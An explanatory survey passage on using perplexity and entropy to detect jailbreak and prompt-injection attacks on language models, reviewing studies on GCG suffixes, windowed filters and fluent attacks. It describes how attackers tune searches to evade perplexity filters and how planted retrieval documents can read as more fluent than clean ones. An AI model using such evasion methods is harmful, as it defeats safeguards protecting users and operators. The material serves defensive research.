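For texts of the same length, ranking by perplexity is then the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio, which no other test can outperform. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) notes that this is optimal and reports nearly perfect separation between real chatbot queries and 128 strings produced by automated search. The argument no longer holds once the attacker searches for strings to which the language model assigns high probability.

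### Perplexity filters in 2023

Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a chatbot to answer requests it would normally refuse. They generated the attacks with GCG, a search method that adds a string to the request. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful requests. On five open models, at most 1% of the attacks passed the filters.

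A strange string raises a text's perplexity less when the rest of the request is long and ordinary. If 100 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole text has a perplexity of only about 50. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks the text ten tokens at a time, and none of the attacks passed it.

On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject about one ordinary prompt in ten and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead.

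In the same experiments, the attacker could also add perplexity to the search objective. With a weight of 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the plain filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the attack worked no better than making the request without it. This trade-off is much steeper than for images, where an attacker can usually fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, but it reflects the search methods available in 2023.

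String length had a less regular effect. At the same weight, strings of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for 20 tokens and 34% for 5. They also passed the windowed filter most often, 32% of the time compared with 17% for 20 tokens and 27% for 5, partly because the filter's window was 10 tokens long.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% of their GCG attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially short ones and those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. Because the attacks were long, the researchers trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. Its reported F2 score, which gives more weight to misses than to false alarms,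 implies at most about two false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts came from the same collections as the training data, so the classifier would probably raise more false alarms in a live service.

The classifier caught none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written. Their perplexity was in the normal range.

### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Automated attacks can now produce text that reads like ordinary writing, so the 2023 detection rates are out of date. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined one such attack and found that it raised a prompt's average perplexity in only 9 of 21 cases. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but not against one that produces readable text.

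Attack text can even be more fluent than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested documents planted in the collections that a language model searches before answering. Perplexity separated planted from clean documents with an AUC of 0.548 on one set of general questions and 0.760 on another. On financial texts the AUC was 0.197, because the planted documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. Flagging unusually low perplexity would have caught many of the attacks there, but it would also have flagged the most fluent clean documents.

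These differences make success rates hard to compare. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time with a perplexity of 5,000 and another succeeds 40% of the time with a perplexity of 50. The first is stronger against a model with no filter, but a filter that rejects prompts with a perplexity above 1,000 would block it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes comparing all attacks under a common perplexity limit, which serves the same purpose as the budget ε for images, and counting the computation each attack uses.

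Perplexity computed by a large language model depends on which model is used, and a high score is hard to explain. The paper therefore uses an n-gram model, which estimates each token's probability by counting short sequences in a large body of text. If "is" follows 2 of every 100 occurrences of "film", its estimated probability after "film" is 0.02. The same perplexity limit can then apply to attacks on any model, and a defender can see exactly which sequence was rare. However, an n-gram model looks back only a few tokens, so text can stay within the limit while making no sense as a whole.

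In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacks made by five search methods. To remove the difference in fluency, they chose 1,012 ordinary prompts with a perplexity distribution similar to that of the more fluent attacks. Using perplexity over the whole prompt to distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts then gave an AUC of 0.46 on LLaMA-2-7B, close to guessing.

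Their own detector uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An attacker who wants fluent text benefits from places where many different tokens would fit, so the attack string may keep entropy high throughout. The detector takes the instructions that the service itself gives the model as a baseline and converts each entropy Hₜ in the user's text into a standardised deviation Zₜ. It then keeps a running total:

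Wₜ = max( 0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ )

Ordinary ups and downs keep returning the total to zero. For example, deviations of 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 give totals of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0. Ten deviations of 1 in a row give a total of 10, although none is remarkable alone. The detector raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Its AUC on the same model was 0.88, and 79.6% of its alarms came inside the attack string, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity.

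Fluent attacks of this kind can therefore still leave statistical traces. But the methods in the benchmark were designed to keep perplexity low or to evade a safety classifier, not to keep entropy steady, so the result is little evidence of whether this detector would catch an attacker who knows about it.

### Fluency and intent

Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and wording can be predictable whatever it asks for. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three short sentences with their GPT-2 perplexities:

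| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1,044.97 |

The typo raises perplexity more than sevenfold without changing the meaning, while the word that reverses the meaning less than doubles perplexity. A filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would reject only the typo.

Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold by the most unusual plain harmful request in their collection, so by design it accepted all of those requests. They meant the filter to catch the strings that GCG adds, and relied on the model to refuse the requests themselves.

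Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks collected from more than 40 public sources. The filter flagged none of 3,000 records. Those records come from only 100 different prompts, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would be, but the result is unsurprising because the filter detects odd wording and these prompts are fluent. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the filter, so their writers had not given up any attack strength to pass it.

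To judge intent, a defender needs a system that responds to what a text means, such as a safety classifier. Running a classifier is slower and takes more compute than calculating perplexity or entropy from probabilities the model already produces. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used their detector to decide which prompts to send to one classifier, LLaMA Guard. On mostly harmless traffic, this cut classifier calls by 17% to 22% without reducing detection quality. But a harmful request in ordinary wording may never reach the classifier, so this filtering is safe only if attacks on the service resemble those in the test.
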